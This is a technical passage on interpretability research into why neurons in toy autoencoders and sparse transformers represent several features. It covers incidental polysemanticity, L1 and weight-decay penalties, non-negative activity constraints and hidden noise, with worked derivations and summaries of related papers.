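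The way features share a neuron also depends on the hidden neurons having no activation function, which lets them be negative as well as positive. The output ReLU then separates the two features by sign. A ReLU on the hidden layer would set the negative values to zero and erase one of the two features. The polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to dog noses and metal poles is different, because both features activate it. A reader pointed out this gap too, saying that it would be more principled to demonstrate sharing in a layer that has both a nonlinearity and spare neurons.

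*Incidental polysemanticity* mentions one way two features could share a neuron without having opposite signs. If the features never occur in the same context, later layers could use the context to tell which is present. For example, a neuron might respond to both a dog's nose and a metal pole, while other neurons indicate whether the image shows an animal or a street. Both features could then activate the neuron positively, as in InceptionV1. A working note by the same authors outlines a possible toy model of this, but the experiments with 256 features test only sharing by opposite signs.

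They also suggest that altering the course of training, for instance by splitting a shared neuron in two, could undo incidental sharing, since the network does not need the sharing to achieve a low loss. The sharing is unnecessary by construction in their model, where no training input contains two features. Another reader thought the result was very sensitive to that assumption.

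## Does the L1 result hold when features occur together?

If a neuron represents dogs with a positive activation and airplanes with a negative one, it fails on a photograph that contains both. No training input in *Incidental polysemanticity* contains two features. A commenter on the post argued that the result probably depends heavily on this choice, and proposed switching each feature on independently with some fixed probability, as Elhage and colleagues did, so that some inputs would contain several features. The commenter predicted that sharing would then fall sharply, and probably to zero if features were frequent enough and training lasted long enough.

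Lecomte agreed that the result is sensitive to this assumption but thought the assumption fairly realistic. He expected the winner-take-all dynamic to dominate most of the time because most pairs of unrelated features very rarely occur together. Neither he nor the reader had experimental evidence, and he said it would be good to quantify and test this. The reader found the reply plausible but still wanted a version of the model with an adjustable rate of co-occurrence.

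The same reader expected that without the penalty every neuron would mix even more features, but accepted Lecomte's reply, described above, that the neuron axes would then have no special status. If features appear together at varying strengths, however, the network can reproduce every input only if all encodings are perpendicular. Without a penalty, these encodings can still have any orientation, as in the rotation example, so most neurons would respond to many features. Adding an L1 penalty gives the arrangement with one feature per neuron the lowest loss of these, at least when features are rare. So the reader was right about which arrangement has the lowest loss, but it is less clear that training reaches it.

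### Two features, one spare neuron

The following calculation is original to this text, and no simulation backs it up yet. Take two features and two neurons, and suppose that training has already put both features on the first neuron with opposite signs. Feature $j$ also has a small weight $e$ on the second neuron, which is otherwise idle:

$$W_i = (1, 0), \qquad W_j = (-1, e).$$

Each feature is present independently with probability $p$ and has strength 1 when present. There are three kinds of input to consider, besides the empty one:

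- If only feature $i$ is present, the output is correct.
- If only feature $j$ is present, its output is $1+e^2$ instead of 1. The squared error is $e^4$, which is negligible for small $e$.
- If both are present, the first neuron's activation is zero and the second's is $e$. The outputs are 0 and $e^2$ instead of 1 and 1, so the squared error is $1 + (1-e^2)^2$, or about $2 - 2e^2$.

Both features are present with probability $p^2$, so the small weight reduces the expected error by $2p^2e^2$. But it also activates the second neuron whenever feature $j$ is present, which adds $\lambda p e$ to the expected penalty. The net change in the loss is approximately

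$$\lambda p e - 2p^2e^2 .$$

This is positive until $e$ exceeds $\lambda/(2p)$, which is 0.05 when $\lambda = 0.01$ and $p = 0.1$. Gradient descent follows the slope of the loss, which changes sign at half that value, so it shrinks a weight below 0.025 back to zero and grows a larger one.

The shared arrangement is therefore a local minimum. Every small change raises the loss, although a large one would lower it. This holds quite generally, because weights on an idle neuron affect the output only through products of two such weights, so the reduction in error is quadratic in $e$, while the penalty is linear. For a small enough $e$, the penalty always exceeds the reduction in error. Without the penalty, only the term $-2p^2e^2$ remains, and sharing is unstable because any nonzero weight on the spare neuron lowers the loss and keeps growing.

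The calculation simplifies by fixing the weights on the shared neuron at $+1$ and $-1$. Training would make them slightly unequal, about 1.03 and $-0.97$ in this example, because one feature can then come through weakly when both are present. This roughly halves the benefit of a small weight on the spare neuron, and $e$ has to reach about 0.1 before the move lowers the total loss. The shared state is still a local minimum with the penalty and unstable without it.

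How hard it is to escape depends strongly on how often the features occur together. One measure of this difficulty is how far feature $j$'s encoding must turn from the shared neuron towards the spare one, with its length kept at one, before the loss drops below its starting value. The results below are for $\lambda = 0.01$.

| Probability of each feature | Loss with a shared neuron | Loss with separate neurons | Turn needed before the loss is lower |
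|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0218 | 0.0020 | 3° |
| 0.01 | 0.00040 | 0.00020 | 24° |
| 0.001 | 0.000022 | 0.000020 | 78° |

If the features never occur together, as in the original model, the barrier covers the full 90 degrees. At $p = 0.1$, sharing multiplies the loss by about eleven, and the barrier covers only a few degrees. At $p = 0.001$, sharing raises the loss by about a tenth, and the barrier covers most of the 90 degrees.

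Longer training would not necessarily help. If the spare neuron's weights are all exactly zero, the neuron has no effect on the output, and the reconstruction error produces no gradient for those weights on any input. The randomness of small training batches doesn't change this. Something else, such as deliberately added noise, would have to push a weight past the threshold.

### Does training reach the shared state?

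The calculation starts from two features that already share a neuron. When features co-occur, early training might prevent them from ever sharing one, and the reader's objection is stronger here.

In the original model, no force separates two features whose encodings are moving towards the same neuron with opposite signs. Co-occurrence adds such a force. If both features are present and their encodings overlap negatively, both outputs are too low, and gradient descent turns the encodings back towards a right angle. Inputs with both features are about $p$ times as common as inputs with one, so this force is about $p$ times as strong as the force against positive overlaps.

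The new force competes with the penalty, which removes a feature's weights on other neurons over a time of about $1/\lambda$. The force acts over a time of about $1/p$. With $p = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, it is roughly ten times faster than the penalty, so a feature could move to its second-best neuron before the penalty has removed its weight there. With $p = 0.001$, the penalty finishes first. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, but it suggests that Lecomte's "very rarely" must mean rarely relative to the penalty's strength. A weaker penalty gives co-occurrence more time to separate the features, whereas in the original model it only slows the process.

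The estimate also considers only two features. With 256 features and $p = 0.1$, an average input would contain about 26 of them, and each would receive interference from all the others at once. A simulation that varied $p$ and $\lambda$ separately would answer much of the question of whether the L1 result holds here, and the model is small enough that this would take little compute.

### An experiment with spare neurons and co-occurring features

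Some evidence comes from an earlier experiment with a different purpose. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) tested whether a network could be trained to have more monosemantic neurons without getting worse at its task. They used 512 features, each present with probability 1/64, so an average input contained eight. Any given pair of features occurred together in only one input out of 4,096, but an average input contained about 32 pairs.

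A fixed random projection compressed the 512 feature values into 64 numbers, and the network had to recover the original values from these. The network had one hidden ReLU layer, usually with 1,024 neurons, twice the number of features. Another reader of Lecomte's post had asked for a test with a nonlinearity and spare neurons, and this setup is close to that. It also rules out features sharing a neuron by using opposite signs.

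Jermyn and colleagues measured how monosemantic a neuron was by presenting each feature alone at full strength and dividing the neuron's largest response by the sum of its responses to all features. They counted a neuron as monosemantic if this ratio exceeded 0.999.

Networks trained with different learning rates (the size of the steps in gradient descent) reached the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron and five had two. At low learning rates, many neurons were polysemantic. Jermyn and colleagues weakly believe that these networks are in separate valleys of the loss, since the number of monosemantic neurons stopped changing once the loss had levelled off. But when some features were much rarer than others, the number kept rising, probably because the network was still learning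 the rarest ones.

They also steered training towards the monosemantic solutions. Monosemantic neurons tended to have negative biases, which suppress weak interference from other features, so they started all biases near $-1$ and let them drift slowly back towards zero. Networks with more than 512 neurons then became highly monosemantic and reached a slightly lower loss than those that started with biases near zero. On a second task, computing the absolute values of the features, more monosemantic networks also had lower losses. So even when features constantly occurred together, some solutions with much less mixing were at least as good, and ordinary training did not always reach them.

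This supports the idea that the course of training, and not only a shortage of neurons, can determine how much neurons mix features. But it does not reproduce the collisions in Lecomte's model, where two features happen to start on the same neuron. Most polysemantic neurons in these networks responded to most of the features. Jermyn and colleagues could not work out what the highly polysemantic networks were doing.

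Even the cleanest networks retained about 65 polysemantic neurons when the compressed input had 64 numbers, 33 when it had 32, and 130 when it had 128. These neurons jointly computed a linear function that adjusted the network's confidence in its outputs, so they were still useful even though the network had a spare neuron for every feature.

When Jermyn and colleagues applied an L1 penalty to the hidden activations, too weak a penalty gave more polysemantic solutions, the opposite of what one might expect after reading *Incidental polysemanticity*. Too strong a penalty hurt performance on the task. The best setting gave about as many monosemantic neurons as the negative biases did, at a somewhat higher loss.

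These results are compatible. Adding the penalty greatly reduces the number of features per neuron in Lecomte's model too, but his result concerns the sharing that remains afterwards. Jermyn and colleagues measured the reduction and did not check whether the remaining shared neurons came from chance collisions.

Their experiment varied how often features occurred, but it doesn't settle whether the L1 result holds when features occur together either. Monosemantic neurons were most common when each feature was present about 3 per cent of the time. Above that, neurons became more polysemantic, and almost none were monosemantic once an average input contained about 128 features. The 64 input numbers cannot carry the exact values of that many features at once, so the network had to recover them approximately. The mixing therefore coincided with a shortage of input dimensions, which Lecomte's model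 does not have, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the prediction that co-occurrence separates features. Monosemantic neurons also became less common at very low frequencies, because the biases drifted back towards zero before most features had appeared often enough for the network to learn them. Slower drift produced more monosemantic neurons.

### When co-occurrence makes mixing worthwhile

A more recent theoretical result seems to contradict the reader's prediction. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, show that features that often occur together can make mixing optimal. They study sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are networks that researchers train on another network's activations to break them down into recognisable features. An SAE describes each activation using only a few of its hidden units, called latents.

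In their model, each feature is either present or absent and has its own direction, perpendicular to all others. The input is the sum of the directions of the features that are present. In the simplest case there are three features, $i$, $j$ and $k$, but only two latents. A monosemantic autoencoder can give $j$ and $k$ a latent each and must leave out $i$. A mixed one can use one latent for $i$ and $j$ together, active only when both are present, and the other for $k$. If both latents may be active at once, the mixed version has the lower error exactly when

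$$p_{ij} + p_{ijk} > p_j + p_{jk},$$

where each $p$ is the probability that the listed features, and no others, are present. The left-hand side is the probability that $j$ appears with $i$, and the right-hand side is the probability that $j$ appears without $i$. So this mixture pays if more than half of $j$'s appearances are in the company of $i$.

Mencattini and colleagues stress that the condition concerns how often features occur together, not whether they are correlated. Two independent features can satisfy it, but only if $i$ is present in more than half of all inputs. For three independent features of equal frequency and two active latents, their other inequalities also imply that no mixture has a lower error than the monosemantic solution unless each feature is present in more than half of inputs. If only one latent may be active, a mixture can have a lower error once each feature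 is present in more than about 38 per cent of inputs. Unrelated features in the toy models discussed here are usually far rarer than that.

The theorem also assumes that there are fewer latents than features and a cap on how many latents can be active. With a latent for every feature and no cap, a monosemantic autoencoder reconstructs every input exactly, so mixing features cannot reduce the error. In a wider autoencoder, a cap or penalty on active latents can still favour a joint latent because it uses one active latent instead of two, but again only for features that often appear together. Mencattini and colleagues conclude that reducing polysemanticity without extra error or extra active latents requires changing the training data. That conclusion applies to the best solution under their assumptions and does not cover networks like those of Jermyn and colleagues, where changing the learning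 rate was enough.

Frequent co-occurrence has opposite effects on the two kinds of sharing. A joint latent in the sparse autoencoder adds the directions of two features, so it is more useful when they often occur together. In Lecomte's model, two features occupy opposite ends of one neuron and cancel when both are present, so frequent co-occurrence makes this incidental sharing more harmful.

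## Do other weight penalties mix features or separate them?

With an L1 penalty, each feature settles on a single neuron, regardless of which other features that neuron already represents. Weight decay, which is more common, doesn't concentrate features on individual neurons in a linear hidden layer. If the neurons' activations also cannot be negative, squared penalties can give each feature its own neurons, depending on which combinations of features occur in the data.

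### Weight decay treats all directions alike

Rotating the linear hidden layer of the toy autoencoder changes neither its outputs nor the L2 penalty that corresponds to weight decay. Every rotation of a code therefore has the same loss, whether it gives each feature its own neuron or spreads every feature over the whole layer.

Under gradient descent with weight decay, rotating the starting weights rotates the whole training path by the same amount. Normally distributed starting weights are equally likely to point in any direction, so all rotations of the final code are equally likely, and in nearly all of them most neurons respond to many features. Gaussian noise in the hidden layer acts much like an L2 penalty, so it doesn't favour the neuron axes either. Optimisers such as Adam can make some rotations more likely than others, because they scale the step for each weight separately.

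Weight decay does affect how long each encoding is. Suppose that a feature is present with probability $p$, has a strength between 0 and 2 (uniformly distributed) when present, and overlaps with no other feature. If its encoding has length $r$ and the L2 penalty has strength $\gamma$, the feature contributes

$$\tfrac{4}{3}\,p\,(1-r^2)^2 + \gamma r^2$$

to the loss, leaving biases aside. The factor 4/3 is the average squared strength. The contribution is lowest at $r^2 = 1 - 3\gamma/(8p)$, or at $r = 0$ if that expression is negative. With $\gamma = 0.01$, a feature present one time in a hundred gets an encoding of length 0.79, and a feature present less than about one time in 270 gets none.

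So while an L1 penalty removes individual weights from an encoding, weight decay keeps or removes whole features.

### Weight decay when features outnumber neurons

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used weight decay to control how much superposition a network has. They trained Elhage and colleagues' autoencoder with 1,000 features and between 10 and 100 hidden neurons. The frequency of the $i$-th most common feature was proportional to $1/i^\alpha$, with $\alpha$ between 0 (all equally common) and 2 (a few common features and many very rare ones). Inputs contained one feature on average. They trained each network for 20,000 steps with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient, so the formula above is only a rough guide to their results.

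After training, the lengths of the encodings clustered near 0 and near 1. Liu and colleagues therefore count a feature as represented if its encoding is longer than 1/2, and measure the share of features that pass:

$$\phi_{1/2} = \frac{\text{number of features with } |W_i| > 1/2}{n}.$$

A network that gives $m$ features a dimension each and ignores the rest represents a share $m/n$ of the features, which is between 1 and 10 per cent here. Networks trained with large weight decay represented about that share. Those trained with small weight decay represented nearly all features, which is possible only if encodings overlap. Small weight decay led to this strong superposition across a wide range of $\alpha$.

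"Small" includes negative values in this experiment, where the weight decay setting ranged from $-1$ to 1. Negative settings pull every encoding towards length one, lengthening short encodings and shortening long ones, unlike ordinary weight decay with the sign reversed. In a second set of networks, with 10,240 features and 8 to 1,024 neurons, Liu and colleagues used a setting of $-1$ for strong superposition and 0.1 for weak. Training therefore explicitly pushed the strong-superposition networks to represent every feature, rather than just leaving out a penalty.

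Reducing overlap in this way raises the loss, because the network ignores features. With weak superposition, the loss was close to 4/3 times the total frequency of the ignored features. Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and the network represents only the 100 most common of 1,000 features. The other 900 account for 31 per cent of all appearances, which gives a loss of about 0.41. Networks of the same width with stronger superposition had a lower loss, even though their feature encodings interfered with each other.

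Large weight decay therefore reduces overlap by leaving features out, not by moving them to separate neurons. The share $\phi_{1/2}$ could not detect such a move anyway, because it depends only on the length of each encoding, not its direction. It is also unclear how far the result applies to language models. Liu and colleagues found strong superposition in the output layers of four families of language models, none of which needed a pull towards length one. They expect weight decay to suppress superposition there too, but they did not train language models with different amounts of weight decay.

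### Neurons that cannot go negative

A biological neuron cannot fire at a negative rate, and a ReLU imposes the same limit on an artificial one. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, combined this limit with L2 penalties on activity and on weights, which they treat as the energy a brain uses. Each of their features always has some value, as the position of an object does, and varies around an average, whereas the features in the toy autoencoder are absent most of the time.

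Suppose that $n$ independent features have mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, and range from $-a$ to $a$. Neuron $k$ responds linearly,

$$h_k = \sum_i W_{ik}\, x_i + c_k ,$$

where $c_k$ is a constant baseline, just large enough that $h_k$ never falls below zero. Because the features are independent, all of them can take their most unfavourable values at once. The baseline must cover that case, so it has to be at least $c_k = a\sum_i |W_{ik}|$.

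The average squared activity of a neuron is its variance plus the square of its baseline. Added up over all neurons, this gives

$$E|h|^2 = \Big(1+\frac{a^2}{\sigma^2}\Big)C + a^2 \sum_k \sum_{i\neq j} |W_{ik}||W_{jk}| ,$$

where $C$ is the total variance of the layer's activity. Whittington and colleagues hold $C$ fixed, since the layer could otherwise save energy by falling silent. Then only the double sum can change, and it is zero exactly when no neuron responds to more than one feature. A neuron with weights 0.8 and $-0.6$, for instance, needs a baseline of 1.4 if $a = 1$, and the square of that is 1.96. Two neurons with one of these weights each need baselines of 0.8 and 0.6, whose squares add up to only 1.

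This penalty separates features, unlike the L1 penalty in Lecomte's model, because it depends on the baseline. Lecomte's penalty sums the absolute weights of one feature across all neurons, so sharing a neuron with another feature adds no extra penalty. The baseline instead sums the absolute weights of one neuron across all features, so a second feature on the neuron raises it. Because the penalty is the square of the baseline, one neuron with two features is penalised more than two neurons with one feature each.

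If neurons' activity can be negative, they need no baseline and the activity cost is $C$, which is the same for every rotation. Whittington and colleagues accordingly find that the L2 costs determine how strongly a layer encodes the features, but don't determine the orientation of the code unless activity is also prevented from going below zero.

They also prove a version for networks that receive only mixtures of the features and must reconstruct these mixtures exactly. If the mixing directions are perpendicular and equally long, and the total size of the output weights is fixed, the linear code with the lowest activity cost again has at most one feature per neuron. The published theorem did not require the code to be linear. After Jacob Zavatone-Veth spotted the error, they added this condition and gave a counterexample without it. The example has two features, uniformly distributed between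 $-1$ and 1, and four neurons with activities

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\pm\frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2}\Big), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\pm\frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2}\Big).$$

Every neuron mixes both features, and the average squared activity is 2/3, half that of the best linear code. This saving comes from using neurons in pairs, not from mixing. Four neurons that keep the features separate, with activities $\mathrm{ReLU}(\pm x_1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(\pm x_2)$, have the same average squared activity and the same total size of output weights. So if a layer has two ReLU neurons available for each feature, the theory gives no reason to expect one code over the other.

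In the simplest experiment, Whittington and colleagues trained a linear network with 188 hidden neurons to predict six mixtures of six independent features from a scrambled version of those features. Separate groups of neurons represented the six features when activity could not fall below zero and both activity and weights had an L2 cost. When any one of these three constraints was removed, neurons mixed features. For nonlinear networks, the evidence has to come from experiments. Networks with five ReLU layers separated the features in every layer with all three constraints. When the researchers first cubed the inputs, the early layers had to do nonlinear work, and only the later layers separated the features. Many ordinary networks have ReLUs and weight decay, but fewer have an explicit cost on activity, so we can't assume that ordinary training separates features in this way.

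### Why an L1 penalty can also mix features

Whittington and colleagues also tried L1 penalties on the same six features. A penalty on activity did not separate the features at any of several strengths, and neither did a penalty on weights. These results differ from those of Lecomte's model, in which an L1 penalty confines each feature to one neuron, because the data differ.

Take two features that are uniformly distributed between $-1$ and 1, and neurons that can go negative. If each feature has its own neuron, the absolute activities add up to 1 on average. If the code is rotated by 45 degrees, the sum on each input is

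$$\frac{|x_1+x_2|}{\sqrt2} + \frac{|x_1-x_2|}{\sqrt2} = \sqrt2\,\max(|x_1|,|x_2|),$$

which averages 0.94. The mixed code therefore has the lower L1 cost. But when only one of the two features is present, the same rotation multiplies the cost by 1.41, as in the earlier rotation example.

If each feature is present independently with probability $p$, the average penalty is $p$ for separate neurons and about $1.41p - 0.47p^2$ for the rotated code. Mixing has the lower penalty only when $p$ is above 0.88. Most features in the toy models discussed here are far rarer than that, so an L1 penalty aligns them with neurons. When Whittington and colleagues trained an autoencoder on inputs from six categories, with exactly one category present at a time, an L1 penalty on activity separated the categories, as expected from this calculation.

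A small, undated blog experiment compared L1 and L2 penalties in networks with 8 features and 12 neurons per hidden layer. Over ten random seeds, the L2 networks had 18 per cent less interference than the L1 networks, but this comparison also replaced the ReLU with GELU, a smoother activation function. When only the penalty differed, the gap was about 8 per cent. The experiment measured overlap between directions in a sparse autoencoder trained on the network's activations, so it does not show whether individual neurons mixed fewer features.

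### When a mixed code has the lower cost

When activity cannot fall below zero, independent features get separate neurons because the values that would lower a mixed neuron's activity most can occur together. If those values never occur together, a mixed neuron needs a smaller baseline to keep its activity non-negative. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact conditions under which the smaller baseline makes mixing worthwhile in a linear autoencoder with non-negative activity and L2 penalties.

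Suppose two features take the values $-1$, 0 and 1 in two datasets. In the first, the features are independent and take these values with probabilities 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8, so all nine combinations occur. In the second, the combination $(-1,-1)$ never occurs. The combinations $(1,1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$ each have probability 1/4, while $(-1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ each have probability 1/8. In both datasets, each feature has mean 0 and variance 3/4, and the two features are uncorrelated. Any difference in penalty must therefore come from which combinations occur.

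With separate neurons, the activities are $x_1 + 1$ and $x_2 + 1$. Each neuron's average squared activity is $3/4 + 1$, so the total is 3.5 for either dataset.

A neuron that responds to the sum $x_1 + x_2$ has a variance of 1.5 in both datasets. In the first dataset, the sum can fall to $-2$, so the neuron needs a baseline of 2 and its penalty is $1.5 + 4 = 5.5$. In the second, the sum never falls below $-1$, so a baseline of 1 is enough and the penalty is $1.5 + 1 = 2.5$.

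The layer can move part of the code to a neuron that responds to the sum of the two features, but it can't replace the separate neurons entirely, because a single neuron cannot convey both features. Suppose each separate neuron keeps 90 per cent of its squared weight, and the remaining 10 per cent goes to this third neuron.

| Code | Average squared activity, all combinations occur | Average squared activity, $(-1,-1)$ missing |
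|---|---|---|
| Two separate neurons | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| One neuron for the sum (cannot convey both features) | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Separate neurons with a 10 per cent share moved to a sum neuron | 3.7 | 3.4 |

Moving the share raises the loss from 3.5 to 3.7 when all combinations are present, but lowers it to 3.4 when one extreme combination is missing.

The output weights must grow slightly to recover the features from the partly mixed code, and the sum of their squares rises from 2 to about 2.02. For a small share $s$, this sum rises by about $2s^2$, while activity falls by $s$. A small enough share therefore reduces the total penalty even if the penalty on weights is strong. This is why the strength of the weight penalty doesn't appear in the general condition of Dorrell and colleagues.

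To state the condition, shift each feature so that its mean is zero, and choose its sign so that its lowest value is no further from zero than its highest. The best code then has one feature per neuron if every possible mixture of features, with weights $w_i$, satisfies

$$\Big(\min \sum_i w_i x_i\Big)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} w_i w_j\, E[x_i x_j] \;>\; \sum_i \big(w_i \min x_i\big)^2 .$$

The first term on the left is the squared baseline of the mixed neuron, and the second is the effect of correlations on its variance. The right side contains the squared baselines that separate neurons would need. If any mixture violates the inequality, the best code contains some mixed neurons. For the sum neuron in the example, the left side is 4 in the first dataset and 1 in the second, and the right side is 2 in both.

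Correlated features can also satisfy the condition. Dorrell and colleagues prove that separate neurons are always best if every pair of features reaches all its extreme combinations, however unevenly those combinations are distributed. They also constructed two datasets that differed by only one point and found separate neurons for the first and mixed neurons for the second.

That sensitivity comes from requiring the network to reconstruct every input perfectly. When the network was allowed some error, the best code ignored very unlikely combinations. So for a real network, combinations that occur often enough to affect the loss matter more than those that are merely possible.

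The same calculation applies to sparse features like those in the toy autoencoder. Suppose two features each have strength 1 and are present independently one time in a hundred. Separate neurons have a total average squared activity of 0.02. A linear neuron that encodes the features with opposite signs, as in Lecomte's benign collisions, would need a baseline of 1 on every input to avoid going negative. Its average squared activity would be about 1.02, roughly 50 times the total for separate neurons. A neuron that adds the features needs no baseline, and its average squared activity is 0.0202, barely more than the total for separate neurons.

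If the features never occur together, adding them in one neuron takes no more activity than separating them. An activity penalty in a non-negative layer therefore strongly discourages sharing by opposite signs, but hardly discourages one neuron from responding positively to two rare features, as the InceptionV1 neuron for dog noses and metal poles does. In the linear theory, the requirement to recover both features prevents complete sharing by addition, but a network that can use other neurons for context might meet that requirement with less separation.

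### Tests in trained networks

Dorrell and colleagues then tested whether the pattern held in networks that the theory does not cover. In one task, a network received an image with one bright pixel and had to output which of nine regions contained the pixel and its position within that region. The hidden layer had ReLUs, and training penalised squared activity and squared weights. When region and position were independent, each hidden neuron specialised in one of them. Without these constraints, the neurons did not specialise.

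Removing extreme combinations from the training data, such as the lowest region number together with the lowest position number, caused the neurons to mix the two answers. Removing the whole diagonal of combinations was more drastic but did not cause mixing. Even at the same level of statistical dependence, correlations between the answers caused less mixing when all extreme combinations remained in the data than when some were missing. A nonlinear autoencoder showed the same pattern, as did a network trained on realistic images with heavy weight penalties and a small set of allowed values for each hidden neuron.

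They also studied recurrent networks, whose activity at each moment feeds into the next. A linear recurrent network had to produce two cosine waves. If one frequency is twice the other, the faster wave is at $+1$ whenever the slower wave is at $-1$, so the two are never at $-1$ together. As the theory predicts, the best network used mixed neurons. If the ratio of the frequencies is irrational, the waves come arbitrarily close to every combination of values, and separate neurons represented them. With ratios such as 2 to 3, the waves miss some combinations but come close enough to the extreme ones that separate neurons were still best. Nonlinear recurrent networks with ReLUs behaved the same way.

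Another recurrent network moved through simulated rooms and had to output its position and its displacement from a reward. Dorrell and colleagues varied the share of rooms in which the reward was at one of two fixed places. Fixed rewards made position and reward correlated, but every combination of the two could still occur as long as some rooms had randomly placed rewards. Neurons encoded position and reward separately until all rooms had fixed rewards, and then they mixed the two.

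This matches a puzzling difference between two rodent studies from 2019. Both recorded grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves. In one study, the rewards stayed in the same places during a day, and the grid cells shifted their firing towards those places. In the other, the animals also searched for randomly placed rewards, and the cells continued to represent space alone. The theory accounts for both results, though neither study was designed to test it and the two may have differed in other ways.

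A neuron can look polysemantic because the researcher has overlooked the one feature it represents. In one of the experiments, a network tracked three objects whose positions were correlated but could occur in any combination, and each neuron represented only one object. If an experimenter knew about only two of the objects, the neurons for the third would seem to respond to both, because the positions were correlated.

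### Language models with few nonzero weights

The networks described so far are small, and their designers chose the features. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested a much stronger restriction on weights in language models. They trained transformers, the type of network current language models use, on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. This limits the number of nonzero weights directly, whereas an L1 penalty also shrinks the weights that remain. They tightened the limit gradually during training, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

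Gao and colleagues then looked for the smallest part of each model, or circuit, that could perform a given task. The 20 tasks were simple choices between two ways to continue a piece of code. To find a circuit, they fixed as many neurons and other channels as possible at their average activity, as long as the model still performed the task to a set standard. Circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than circuits in ordinary dense models with the same training loss. Removing only the circuit severely reduced performance on the task, so the model depended on it.

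One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, determines whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. One of its neurons responds positively to either kind of opening quotation mark. Another responds positively to double marks and negatively to single ones. This second neuron uses opposite signs like a benign collision, but for two related alternatives. An attention head, a component that copies information between positions in a text, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to identify its type.

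This circuit is unusually easy to understand. Its main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Some of its nodes responded to a single feature throughout the training data, but others did not. On more complex tasks, Gao and colleagues found concepts spread over several nodes that also took part in other tasks, though much less than in dense models.

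The size of a circuit shows how compactly a model performs a task, not how many features each neuron represents. The models were also restricted so that only about one activation in four could be nonzero. Still, Gao and colleagues report that with sparser weights they could allow more nonzero activations before features became polysemantic, which suggests that the weights themselves contributed to the separation. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models have an individual meaning that one can state and test, far more than in dense models.

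Separation greatly reduced capability. When the total number of weights was fixed, making a model sparser gave smaller circuits but a higher loss on the training data. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and lowered the loss, because each neuron then had fewer connections. The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar capability. Gao and colleagues had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

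They offer two possible explanations for the polysemantic nodes that remain. A small amount of superposition across a few nodes may be useful to the model, or the models may still be too narrow and would separate more features if they had far more neurons. Chance collisions like those in Lecomte's model are a third possibility. Wider models would also have fewer chance collisions, so we could not tell from the effect of width alone which explanation is right.

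## How can random noise in hidden neurons lock features together?

Besides regularisation, Lecomte and colleagues name neural noise as a cause of incidental polysemanticity. They argue that with noise, as with an L1 penalty, training strengthens overlaps that arose by chance in the starting weights. According to Shi and colleagues, Lecomte's group established this in stylised settings and also observed it in trained models. The reason is less obvious for noise than for an L1 penalty, because the penalty favours the neuron axes by construction, whereas noise only blurs the hidden activations. Whether noise favours single neurons depends on the shape of its distribution and on what happens to the activations afterwards.

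The calculations for hidden noise below are original to this text, not the work of Lecomte and colleagues, and no simulation has confirmed them yet.

### Noise as an implicit penalty

This setup uses the toy autoencoder with its linear hidden layer and no L1 penalty. On every input, neuron $k$ receives a random perturbation $\xi_k$ with mean 0 and variance $s^2$, independent of the input and of the other neurons' noise. The hidden activations are then $h = W^Tx + \xi$, and the noise that reaches output $i$ is $W_i \cdot \xi$.

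Suppose first that the output has no ReLU. If output $i$ would have an error of $e_i$ without noise, its expected squared error with noise is

$$E\big[(e_i - W_i\cdot\xi)^2\big] = e_i^2 + s^2|W_i|^2 .$$

The cross term disappears because the noise averages to zero. Noise therefore adds an L2 penalty of strength $s^2$ to the loss on each input. Like weight decay, this penalty shortens encodings without favouring any direction. The shape of the noise distribution doesn't matter, because only its variance appears in the formula.

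The shape of the noise distribution can matter when the output has a ReLU, but Gaussian noise still favours no axis. If every neuron receives independent Gaussian noise of the same size, the noise has the same distribution after any rotation of the hidden layer. Its effect on the outputs depends only on the lengths and inner products of the encodings, which a rotation leaves unchanged. Gaussian noise is the only independent noise with this symmetry. Any other shape distinguishes the neuron axes from other directions, though this affects training only if the loss depends on more than the noise's variance.

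### What the fourth power shows

The difference appears in the average fourth power of the noise at an output. For an encoding $w$ and independent noise with excess kurtosis $\kappa$ on each neuron,

$$E[(w\cdot\xi)^4] = 3s^4|w|^4 + \kappa s^4 \sum_k w_k^4 .$$

This follows from expanding the fourth power. Terms that contain a single factor of some $\xi_k$ average to zero. Each neuron contributes $(3+\kappa)s^4w_k^4$ by itself, and each pair of neurons contributes $6s^4w_k^2w_l^2$. The first term in the result depends only on the encoding's length. The sum in the second term is largest when all the weight is on one neuron and smallest when it is spread evenly.

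Now let each neuron's noise be $+s$ or $-s$ with equal probability, so its excess kurtosis is $-2$. With $w = (1, 0)$, the output noise is $+s$ or $-s$, so its average fourth power is $s^4$. With $w = (0.71, 0.71)$, the noise from the two neurons cancels half the time and adds up to about $\pm1.41s$ the other half. The variance is still $s^2$, but the average fourth power is $2s^4$. Spreading the encoding evenly over more neurons brings this average close to $3s^4$, the value for Gaussian noise.

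This is the kurtosis of the noise, not that of the features, which mattered in the squaring network of Scherlis and colleagues.

### How the output ReLU makes the shape matter

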